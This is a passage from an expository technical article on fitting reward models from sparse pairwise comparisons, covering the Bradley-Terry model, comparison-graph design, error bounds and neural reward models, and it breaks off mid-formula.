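# Learning reward models from sparse pairwise comparisons, and checking them through the values they recover

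## What is a reward model, and how is it learned from comparisons?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a single number to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. A higher number means that people would like the output better. Developers rarely write this function by hand. They fit it to a large set of labels, each of which records which of two outputs a person or another AI system judged to be better. The wider method of training AI systems on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

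Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it needs a reward after each attempt. In Go, the reward comes from the rules, which determine whether a game is won or lost. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no equivalent. Developers therefore have to derive the reward from data. They usually start with a model that already handles text and replace its last layer with a small one, so that the model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's value.

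Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several uses for a reward model's score. The simplest is ranking answers. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates, say, sixteen answers to one prompt and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, developers train the original model further on only the top answers. The best-known use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model in training, called the policy, produces answers and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that developers normally penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because otherwise it may exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward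 model, but it relies on the same statistical assumption about preferences.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Annotators can compare two outputs without sharing a scale. When they instead give each output a score, perhaps from 1 to 5, one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, lists this inconsistency among the known limits of absolute scoring, along with the trouble raters have in separating two outputs of similar quality.

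Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose comparisons for this reason when they extended the approach to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their annotators watched two clips of behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward.

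The paper reports that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring, but gives no figure for this. To test whether comparisons are a worse signal to learn from, the researchers replaced the annotators with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted the reward model either to the program's comparisons or to its exact totals. Comparisons did much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary so widely in size that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, neither signal was consistently better.

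*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) finds that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings, but cites Wang and Shah (2019) as arguing the opposite. Ratings are quick, often a single click, but good outputs tend to get the maximum score, so ratings don't distinguish between them. Comparisons can distinguish them, but require reading two texts for each label. Fageot and colleagues therefore propose collecting both, and treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold between good and bad. In their simulations, a mixture beat either kind alone on the same budget, provided that the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons went mainly to those items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons are most useful once it is fairly clear which items are in contention.

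Comparing two answers side by side can also bias judgments by magnifying small, often unimportant differences in tone or style, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* shows.

Most developers train on comparisons. Many let annotators indicate how strongly they prefer one response, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers usually train only on which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

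### From a reward gap to a probability

A label records only which output won. Getting from wins to numbers takes an assumption about how values produce preferences, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write r_A and r_B for the values of outputs A and B. Then

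P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap, and the logistic function, written σ below, turns it into the probability that A wins. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The odds that A wins are exp(r_A − r_B) to 1, so each extra unit of gap multiplies them by about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' points estimates who will win. Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but uses a Gaussian curve instead of the logistic one.

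Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the quantity that training maximises is the log-likelihood:

log L = sum over all labels of log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Suppose four annotators compare A with B, and three of them prefer A. If A's reward exceeds B's by g, the log-likelihood of their labels is 3 log σ(g) + log σ(−g). At g = 0 it is −2.77. At g = 3 it is lower, −3.19, because a gap that large makes the one dissenting label very unlikely. The log-likelihood reaches its maximum of −2.25 when σ(g) equals the observed share of 3/4, which happens at g = log 3, or about 1.10.

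Now suppose four annotators compare B with C, and three of them prefer B. The gap between B and C is then also log 3. Nobody has compared A with C, but the fitted values imply a gap of log 3 + log 3 = log 9, which gives A a 9/10 probability of winning. This is how the statistical model fills in pairs that no one has judged. The prediction is reliable only if all three outputs lie on a single scale.

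The example uses a separate-value model, which treats each output's value as a free number. A neural reward model maximises the same sum but is a feature-based model. It computes each value from the output's content, so it can also score outputs that no annotator has seen. Programmers usually write the objective as a loss to minimise, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over the labels. The loss for a label is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 below.

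### The constant that labels cannot fix

The formula depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding 10 to every value leaves each difference unchanged, since (r_A + 10) − (r_B + 10) = r_A − r_B, so the probabilities and the log-likelihood also stay the same. The labels therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale, however many there are.

Statisticians set the zero point by convention. They may require the values to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does, or set one chosen output to zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero before training on them. The size of the gaps between values can't be chosen by convention, at least as long as the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Doubling every value would change a predicted preference probability of 73 per cent to 88 per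 cent, and checking against the labels can show that the new prediction is wrong.

A further complication for language models is that annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public set of human judgements, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The label gives information only about the gap between these two answers, so it does not rank either of them against an answer to a different prompt, such as a request for a poem.

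Let r(x, y) be the value of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence* that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give exactly the same preference probabilities, because c(x) cancels in every comparison between answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore determine the values only up to a separate constant for each prompt. A neural network still outputs some overall level for each prompt, but that level comes from the network's design and training and can't be checked against the labels.

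Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt matters for some uses of a reward model but not others. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it only ranks answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty is also unaffected, at least in theory. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities for each prompt to add up to one. The constant multiplies every answer's probability before rescaling by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

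Rejection sampling can go wrong when it compares values across prompts. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four answers to each, and two ways of choosing five answers to train on. The first takes the best answer to each prompt. The second takes the five highest-valued answers overall, which include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Adding 0.35 to the values of all four answers to the fifth prompt changes no preference probability and leaves the first method's choices the same, but the second method now picks two answers to the fifth prompt and none to the first.

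### Far more pairs than anyone can label

In the comparison graph, each output is a point, and a link joins two points if someone has compared them. If a chain of links connects two outputs, the labels carry some information about the gap between their values, as they did for A and C above. If no chain connects them, a separate-value model can't estimate the gap, because each disconnected part of the graph has its own free constant. This is why each prompt has its own constant when outputs are compared only within prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the corresponding point about neural reward models, that values are meaningfully comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect.

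Labelling every pair would remove any doubt about links, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs. With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten outputs make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. One annotator could label 45 pairs in an afternoon. At the three to five seconds that short clips took, labelling each of the 499,500 pairs once would take between 416 and 694 hours, and long answers take much longer to read than a clip takes to watch. Each pair would also have only one label, which is a noisy measurement of a probability.

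Real comparison graphs are therefore sparse, meaning that most possible links are missing. Five thousand labels on a thousand outputs cover at most about 1 per cent of the pairs. Learning from so few pairs is workable because the Bradley-Terry model has far fewer unknowns than there are pairs. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities for n outputs if every pair can behave differently, but only n − 1 free values if all outputs share one scale. For a thousand outputs, that is 999 unknowns instead of 499,500.

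Developers can get several labels at once by asking annotators to rank answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labels from the same ranking contain much of the same information. When the developers shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they grouped the pairs from each prompt and averaged their loss.

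### Choosing the pairs and judging the result

When comparisons are sparse, someone has to decide which pairs to label, because labels cost money and some are more useful than others. Comparing two of the worst outputs, for example, does little to help a developer find the best one. Developers can draw pairs at random or use active selection, which chooses the next pairs based on the current fit. Active selection fits poorly with much of the standard theory, which, as Fang and colleagues note, implicitly assumes that the choice of pairs is independent of the outputs' values.

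The other problem is how to check the recovered values, which are the numbers the fitted model assigns. In a simulation or an Atari game, the researcher can look up the true reward, but a chatbot's answers have no true reward to look up. Zhao recommends checking how often the model picks the winner in held-out comparisons (labelled pairs not used in the fit), whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration), and how a policy behaves after training on its rewards.

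A good fit to the labels does not solve this second problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes which reward a dataset yields from whether that reward is good, meaning that outputs with high values also perform well in use. Zhao gives the example of a medical question with two answers, one cautious and open about its uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. An annotator prefers the cautious one. The label doesn't show how much weight the annotator gave to caution and how much to brevity, so two reward models could both predict it correctly but disagree about the next pair of answers.

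## How few comparisons can fix a value for every output?

N − 1 labels never yield usable values for a separate-value model of N outputs, even though the model has only N − 1 unknowns and that many labels can link all the outputs in a single chain.

### When the estimates are finite

When three of four annotators preferred A to B, the best-fitting gap was log 3, about 1.10. Suppose instead that all four prefer A. The log-likelihood is then 4 log σ(g), which equals −1.25 at g = 1, −0.19 at g = 3 and −0.0002 at g = 10. It keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The same happens with any output that wins all its comparisons, because raising its value makes all its labels more probable.

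Groups of outputs can have the same problem even if no single output has a perfect record. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, as have C and D, and A and B have won every comparison with C and D. Raising the values of A and B by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged and makes every label across the two groups more probable, so the gap between the groups is infinite.

In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for the estimated values to be finite and unique. As Fang and colleagues state it, the condition holds if and only if, for every division of the outputs into two groups, some output in the first group has beaten some output in the second. Either group can count as the first, so each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if each label is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, the condition holds when every output can be reached from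 every other by following the arrows.

The condition fails if every label agrees with a single ranking, because the top output never loses and its value is infinite. It also fails with only N − 1 labels. If those labels link the outputs in a chain, cutting any link leaves two groups with only one label between them. The condition requires each group to have a win over the other, and one label provides only one win.

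In such cases, software usually stops optimising at some point and returns a large number instead of "infinity". *Resorting Media Ratings* documents a tool that ranks a list of items from its owner's comparisons, with a sample run on 23 anime series. The tool starts by turning the owner's old ratings into comparisons between neighbours in the list, so series rated 7 begin with only wins over series rated 6. Partway through the run, the tool puts the series rated 6 at about −21, those rated 7 at about 0, and those rated 9 or 10 between 19 and 23. A gap of 20 means odds of roughly 485 million to one, but here it is based on a handful of comparisons that all went the same way. The standard errors are about 18,000, which shows that the comparisons don't fix these values.

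### What a prior repairs, and at what cost

The usual repair is a prior, which is an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the labels. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance s², fitting maximises

log L − (sum of r² over all outputs) / (2s²).

The second term is also called a ridge penalty. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the values grow, so the best fit can no longer have infinite values. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this fit has exactly one solution for any set of labels. They also prove that an output's value rises when it wins more, and that one new comparison can move the values only by a bounded amount. This limit matters on websites, where users often click the wrong button.

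The drawback of using a prior is that the fitted values depend partly on it. When A has won all four comparisons with B, a prior variance of 1 gives a fitted gap of 1.48, which predicts that A wins 81 per cent of the time. A prior variance of 10 gives a gap of 3.18, which raises the prediction to 96 per cent. The labels are the same in both cases and don't show which prediction is better.

A prior also shrinks gaps that would be finite without it. If A won three of four comparisons, the prior with variance 1 cuts the gap from 1.10 to 0.68 and the predicted win rate from 75 to 66 per cent. If A won 30 of 40, the gap falls only to 1.03. Outputs with few labels therefore move most toward the average, and an excellent output with two labels can end up below a good one with twenty.

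### Fitting the values step by step

At the maximum of the log-likelihood, each output's actual number of wins equals the number the fitted model expects. Write π for exp(r), which statisticians call the strength of an output, so that i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Let W_i be the wins of output i and n_ij the number of labels on the pair i and j. The condition is

W_i = sum over j of n_ij π_i / (π_i + π_j).

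Taking π_i out of the sum gives the update that Zermelo used in 1929:

new π_i = W_i / [sum over j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j)].

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Set every strength to 1.
2. Apply the update to every output.
3. Rescale the strengths so that their product is 1, which makes the values sum to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms to get the values.

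Hunter showed in 2004 that this is a minorise-maximise algorithm. Each round maximises a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths, so the log-likelihood can't fall. If Ford's condition holds, the procedure converges to the maximum-likelihood strengths from any starting point.

For an example, take four outputs in a chain, with four labels each on A–B, B–C and C–D, and let the earlier letter win three of the four each time. The exact solution is a gap of log 3 on each link and 3.30 from A to D. The win totals are 3 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. In the first round, A's new strength is 3 / (4/2) = 1.5, B and C both get 4 / (8/2) = 1, and D gets 1 / (4/2) = 0.5. In the second round A gets 3 / (4/2.5) = 1.875, and so on. (Rescaling doesn't affect the gaps, so these figures leave it out.)

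| Round | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap C–D | Gap A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| Exact | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.30 |

After one round, B and C are still tied because each won four of its eight comparisons, even though B won three of the four between them. Only later rounds account for the strength of the opponents. Close to the solution, each round on this graph removes only 3/16 of the remaining error.

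Newman's variant, published in 2023, rearranges the same condition so that wins and losses appear separately:

new π_i = [sum over j of w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / [sum over j of w_ji / (π_i + π_j)],

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j. On the chain above, three rounds bring the A–D gap to 3.16, provided that each update uses the latest strengths of the other outputs. That proviso turns out to be essential. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the variant can fail to converge if a program updates all the strengths at once from the old ones. Fang and colleagues note that the danger arises when the outputs fall into two sets with nearly all comparisons running between the sets, as with the odd and even places in a chain.

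### Why the shape of the graph matters

Even when an algorithm finds the values that best fit the labels, those values can be far from the true ones. How far depends on how many labels there are and which pairs have them.

If one pair of outputs, A and B, has k labels and A's true chance of winning is p, the observed share of wins for A has variance p(1 − p)/k. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function, (p(1 − p))², gives the variance of the estimated gap between their values, 1 / (k p(1 − p)). Each label therefore adds p(1 − p) to the Fisher information, which measures how much the labels narrow the uncertainty about the gap. For two nearly equal outputs, that is about 1/4 per label, so k labels leave a variance of about 4/k. A label adds only 0.045 if the true gap is 3, because the same output nearly always wins.

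In a chain of nearly equal outputs, the gap between the two ends is the sum of the gaps along the chain. The errors on separate links are independent, so their variances add. If two separate routes join the same two outputs, the best estimate weights each route by the reciprocal of its variance, and the reciprocals add to give the reciprocal of the combined variance. Electrical resistances combine in the same way in series and in parallel. If each link with k labels is treated as a resistor of size 4/k, the variance of the estimated gap between any two outputs is the resistance between them.

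With 10 nearly equal outputs and 45 labels, the resistor rules give these results:

- **Chain.** Nine links with five labels each have a variance of 0.8 per link. The gap between the two ends has a variance of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2.
- **Star.** One output is the hub and the other nine are compared only with it, five times each. Any two of the nine are two links apart, so the largest variance is 1.6.
- **All pairs once.** Two outputs have one direct link with resistance 4 and eight routes through a third output with resistance 8 each. The reciprocals add up to 1/4 + 8/8 = 1.25, so every gap has a variance of 0.8.

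The Petersen graph, a network of ten points, is a good compromise. Each output is compared with three others, and no two outputs are more than two links apart. The graph uses 15 of the 45 pairs, with three labels per pair, and its largest variance is 1.07.

| Design | Pairs with labels | Labels per pair | Largest variance of a gap | Average variance of a gap | Second-smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
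| Chain | 9 | 5 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Star | 9 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Petersen graph | 15 | 3 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 6 |
| All pairs once | 45 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 |

A variance of 7.2 means a standard error of 2.7, so an analyst using the chain could easily conclude that one of two equally good outputs would win 94 per cent of the time.

These variances are approximations that work best with many labels, and they ignore the risk of infinite estimates. Five labels comparing two equal outputs all agree with probability 1/16. The chain and the star give finite estimates only if both outputs in each of the nine linked pairs win at least once, which happens with probability (15/16)⁹, or 56 per cent. When every pair is compared once, Ford's condition holds 96 per cent of the time.

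Another weakness of the star is that every comparison includes the hub. If the hub's value is 3 above the others, the variance of a gap between two of them rises from 1.6 to about 8.9, and Ford's condition holds about once in a million attempts.

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) generalizes the resistor picture, treating each compared pair as a unit resistor. It concludes that the square root of the resistance is the graph property that matters most for the relative error. The square root is expected because resistance corresponds to a variance and the error to a standard deviation.

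### The graph Laplacian and its second-smallest eigenvalue

Calculating resistances one by one is impractical for a thousand outputs. The graph Laplacian puts the whole design into one matrix. Its diagonal entry for an output is the number of labels that involve that output, and the entry for a pair is minus the number of labels on that pair. For a chain A–B–C with five labels per link, the rows are (5, −5, 0), (−5, 10, −5) and (0, −5, 5).

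Multiplying the Laplacian on both sides by a list of values v gives the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the two values compared. When outputs are nearly equal, a quarter of this sum is the information the labels carry about the pattern v. If all the values in v are the same, the sum is zero, so the labels cannot fix a constant added to every output's value. This pattern gives the Laplacian its smallest eigenvalue, 0.

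The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures the graph's connectivity and corresponds to the pattern that the labels determine worst, apart from the constant. In the chain of ten, this pattern is a gradual slope from one end to the other. Neighbours differ only a little, so each label gives little information about the slope. λ₂ is 0.49 for this chain, compared with 10 when every pair has one label. If the graph is disconnected, λ₂ is zero.

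Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used this to bound the error for a class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. If the number of labels, m, is large enough, the total squared error of the maximum-likelihood values is at most a constant times N/λ₂. No method can guarantee a total below a constant times N²/m. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian add up to 2m, so λ₂ can't exceed 2m/(N − 1). If a design's λ₂ is within a constant factor of this maximum, its error is at most a constant times N²/m, and no other design can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

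Comparing all pairs passes this test, as do the star and expanders, which are sparse networks without bottlenecks. Chains, rings and barbells fail it. A barbell has two groups with labels on every pair inside each group but only one link between the groups. For these three designs, the guaranteed error lies between order N³/m and order N⁴/m, so with a thousand outputs it is on the order of a thousand or more times larger than for the designs that pass. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders when labels are scarce, because an expander needs only a small multiple of N labels, far fewer than covering all pairs.

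The bounds are more useful for ranking designs than for predicting errors. Their constants depend on how widely the true values spread. For the Bradley-Terry model, the factor in the upper bound is about 23 if all values lie between −1 and 1, and about 41,000 if they lie between −3 and 3. In simulations with the narrower range, the error was never more than about 9 times N²/m.

Shah and colleagues also tested the designs on people, recruiting 140 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of three tasks with known answers: judging the areas of circles, people's ages in photographs and distances between American cities. Each worker got comparisons from one of five designs, and each estimate pooled the answers of five workers. Comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst, as the theory predicts, even though nobody had checked that the workers' answers followed the assumed model.

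A large number of comparisons doesn't guarantee good connectivity. Fang and colleagues calculated λ₂ for several graphs after rescaling it for the number of comparisons per item. A network of 1,103 tennis players with 125,137 matches scored 0.053. A simulated random graph with 1,000 items and only 16,481 comparisons scored 0.665. Tennis players mostly meet others of their own era, so the link between past and present champions runs through a long series of intermediate players. (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* extends λ₂ to models that compute values from features.)

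### The N log N limit

According to Shah and colleagues' bounds, a number of labels proportional to N is enough to keep the average error per output at a fixed level. Getting every value right requires more labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) puts the theoretical lower limit for random comparisons at order N log N. The best procedure it cites, from a 2020 paper by Han, Ye, Tan and Chen, needs order N log³ N.

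For a thousand outputs, N log N is about 6,900 and N log³ N is about 330,000, or two thirds of all possible pairs. Both are orders of growth with unstated constants, so these figures show only how far apart the two are. Fang and colleagues report that later proofs have closed the gap. Accurate values for all outputs at once now require labelling each pair with probability of order (log N)/N, or order N log N labels in total.

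The logarithm arises because random pairing may leave some outputs out of every comparison. With m random pairs, the expected number of missing outputs is about N exp(−2m/N), and bringing that below one takes (N/2) log N labels.

Even if every output appears equally often, chance can violate Ford's condition. Suppose a thousand equally good outputs get ten labels each, 5,000 labels in all. The chance that an output wins all ten comparisons is 1/1,024, so on average about one output wins every time and about one loses every time. Both get infinite values. To avoid this, the number of labels per output must still grow with log N, whatever the design. Random pairing makes the problem worse because some outputs get only a few labels. With 5,000 random pairs, we expect between six and seven outputs without a loss and as many without a win.

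Real outputs also differ in quality, and the best win nearly every time. In practice, a fit with a few labels per output therefore needs a prior, even if it meets the theory's connectivity requirements.

### Designs to choose in advance

The simplest design that spreads the labels evenly is a random regular graph, in which every output has the same number of partners, chosen at random. Such graphs are very likely to be expanders. For a large number of nearly equal outputs with k partners each and one label per pair, the variance of a typical gap is about 8(k − 1) / (k(k − 2)) by the resistor rules. With ten partners each, the variance is 0.9 and the standard error is 0.95. For a thousand outputs, this design requires 5,000 labels. If the same 5,000 labels were arranged in a chain, the gap between the ends would have a variance of about 800.

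A standard error of 0.95 is still large, since the better of two outputs wins 73 per cent of the time when their true values differ by 1. Comparing each output with 40 others, which takes 20,000 labels, reduces the error to 0.45. So 5,000 labels on a thousand outputs are enough to separate good outputs from bad ones, but not to rank outputs of similar quality.

A Swiss-style tournament fixes the number of rounds in advance and pairs outputs with similar records in each round. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rank an AI agent's attempts at a programming task, with the same model as the judge. If there are fewer than five attempts, the judge compares all pairs. Otherwise, the number of rounds for N attempts is log₂ N, rounded up, plus 2, but never more than N − 1. Six attempts take five rounds of three comparisons, which cover all 15 possible pairs.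 Eight attempts take five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 of the 28 possible pairs. The number of comparisons is again of order N log N, and a thousand outputs would take 12 rounds and 6,000 comparisons.

Pairing similar outputs keeps the information per label close to its maximum of 1/4. With only five comparisons per attempt, though, perfect records are common, and Wu and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model with a ridge penalty. Training on the resulting scores improved the agent. For example, the smaller of their two models solved 34.7 per cent of a benchmark's tasks instead of 32.1 per cent. But the experiments didn't test the Swiss schedule against all pairs or random pairs, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by making fewer comparisons. The pairings also depend on earlier results, so the schedule is not fully fixed. "Which pair should be labelled next?" covers rules that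 go further and choose each pair from the current fit.

Sorting algorithms also need order N log N comparisons. Quicksort compares every output with one chosen output, splits the list into better and worse, and repeats the process within each part. *Resorting Media Ratings* uses this count to set its default number of questions, which is 73 for 23 series. However, sorting fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry model. If a label is wrong, plain quicksort puts an output in the wrong part of the list and never moves it back. If every label is correct, the labels all agree with one ranking, so Ford's condition fails and the sort gives an order but no finite gaps between values.

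The choice of design also depends on how far one trusts the Bradley-Terry formula. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies a model called noisy sorting, in which the better of two outputs wins with the same probability whatever the gap between them. Given unlimited labels, a connected graph is enough to recover the values under Bradley-Terry, but not under noisy sorting if the graph contains a large set of outputs that were never compared with one another. In a star, for example, every output better than the hub beats it equally often, so those outputs can't be ranked even with infinitely many labels. Comparing all pairs, or using a dense random graph, is safer when the size of a gap may not determine how often people agree.

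Datasets for training reward models fall far short of all these designs. Sun and colleagues note that N answers typically have only N/2 comparisons, with each answer compared once. HH-RLHF, a public set of judgements on how helpful and harmless chatbot answers are, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 answers, whereas N log N comparisons would be about 4 million. Its answers form 160,000 unconnected pairs with one label each, so fitting a separate value to every answer would put an infinite gap between the two values in each pair. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole language models by users' votes on their answers, has 136,000 comparisons of 53 models in Fang and colleagues' table, so fitting a separate value to each model works well.

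## How does a neural reward model learn when each output is compared only once?

Datasets such as HH-RLHF have only N/2 labels for N answers, far too few to fit a separate value for each answer. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask why the Bradley-Terry model still works on these datasets. It also works on Chatbot Arena, but by the count the paper cites, Chatbot Arena has more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model.

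When each output's value is fitted separately, a prior keeps the values finite but doesn't make them useful. If every output appears in exactly one comparison, a Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives every winner a value of 0.34 and every loser −0.34. An excellent answer that beat a good one gets the same value as a poor answer that beat a terrible one, so the values show only which output won each comparison.

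### Values computed from features

A reward model can learn from one comparison per output because it computes each value from the output's features, so a comparison involving one output also changes the values of similar outputs. Statisticians have used this idea since at least 1973, when Springall wrote the value as a weighted sum of known features. Sports analysts also use it to rate a team from its composition or funding before it has played. For a chatbot's answers, the features usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

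Write φ_A for the features of output A and w for the weights, so that r_A = w · φ_A (each feature times its weight, added up). The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (φ_A − φ_B)).

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. The inputs are the differences between the two outputs' features, and the outcome is whether A won. The regression has no constant term, because a constant added to both values cancels.

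Suppose each answer has two features: whether it cites a source and whether it is long. Annotators compare eight pairs of short answers in which only one answer cites a source, and they prefer that answer six times. In eight more pairs, one answer is long and cites a source, the other is short and doesn't, and annotators prefer each kind four times. Each of the 32 answers is different and appears only once. The model fits the first eight labels best when σ(w_source) = 3/4, so w_source is log 3, or 1.10. It fits the other eight best when σ(w_source + w_long) = 1/2, so w_long is −1.10. The fitted model then predicts that a short answer with a source beats a long one with a source 75 per cent of the time, although no annotator has compared two such answers.

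The standard errors of the two weights are large, at 0.82 and 1.08, because there are only sixteen labels. A hundred times as many labels, on 3,200 different answers, would cut them to 0.08 and 0.11. In a model with a separate value for each answer, the new answers would add new unknowns, and the extra labels would not make any existing value more accurate.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, analyse a model with both parts. Each item has a free value, and a neural network adds an effect of features that change from one comparison to the next, such as a tennis player's age. For m labels on N items, the error bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

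m^(−s/(2s + d)) + √(N/m),

where d is the number of features and s measures how smoothly the effect varies with them. The first term comes from learning the feature effect and shrinks as labels accumulate, whatever the number of items. The second comes from the free values. With N/2 labels it equals √2 however large the dataset is. The theorem assumes denser comparisons than that, so it doesn't cover the reward-modelling case directly, but the formula shows which part of the model needs repeated comparisons.

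A model that relies on features gives two answers with the same features the same value, so it cannot penalise a factual error that the features don't capture. Its estimates can also become infinite again. With fewer labels than features, some choice of weights will usually predict every label correctly, and scaling those weights up always improves the fit. Embeddings often contain thousands of numbers, so a linear model trained on a small dataset needs a penalty on its weights or early stopping.

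### What the theory guarantees for neural networks

A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function of the embedding. Sun and colleagues prove that its predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate. Leaving out some constants, the bound for m labels is

risk ≤ C · B · L · log²(m) · m^(−(1 + a)s / ((1 + a)s + d)).

The risk is the average extra log loss from using the model's estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. The definition caps each logarithm at B, so one overconfident mistake can't make the average infinite. L is the number of layers in the network, d is the length of the embedding, s is again the smoothness of the true reward, and C is a constant. The number a describes how rare one-sided comparisons are. The chance that an output's probability of winning is below t must be at most a constant times t^a.

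The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that the network's weights are bounded and sparse, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It holds even if no output appears twice and the two outputs in a pair answer different prompts. Labels that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model are covered in "What is recovered when preferences do not fit a single scale?"

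This proves convergence but gives little information about its speed. If s = 2, a = 0 and the embedding has ten entries, the last factor in the bound falls as m^(−1/6), so halving that factor takes 64 times as many labels. With 2,000 entries, it takes 2^1001 times as many. The theorem therefore can't explain why tens of thousands of labels are enough in practice. Real preferences probably depend on far fewer directions in the embedding than its length suggests, but the proof doesn't use this.

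A corollary converts errors in probabilities into errors in reward gaps. Over most of the embedding space, the error in a gap is at most of order

ε · (√p + √p̂) / (p̃(1 − p̃)),

where p is the true probability that the first output wins, p̂ is the predicted one, p̃ lies between them, and ε shrinks as labels accumulate. The denominator is the slope of the logistic function, which is nearly flat at large gaps. If the true gap is 0, an error of half a percentage point in the probability moves the estimated gap by only 0.02. If the true gap is 5, the better output wins 99.3 per cent of the time, and the same error puts the estimate anywhere between 4.4 and 6.4. The labels can show that one output is much better than another, but they give a poor estimate of how much better. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare outputs whose values are fairly close.

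Large gaps do make it easier to get the order right. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the fitted model ranks first. Their main term is of order

m^(−s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2c))),

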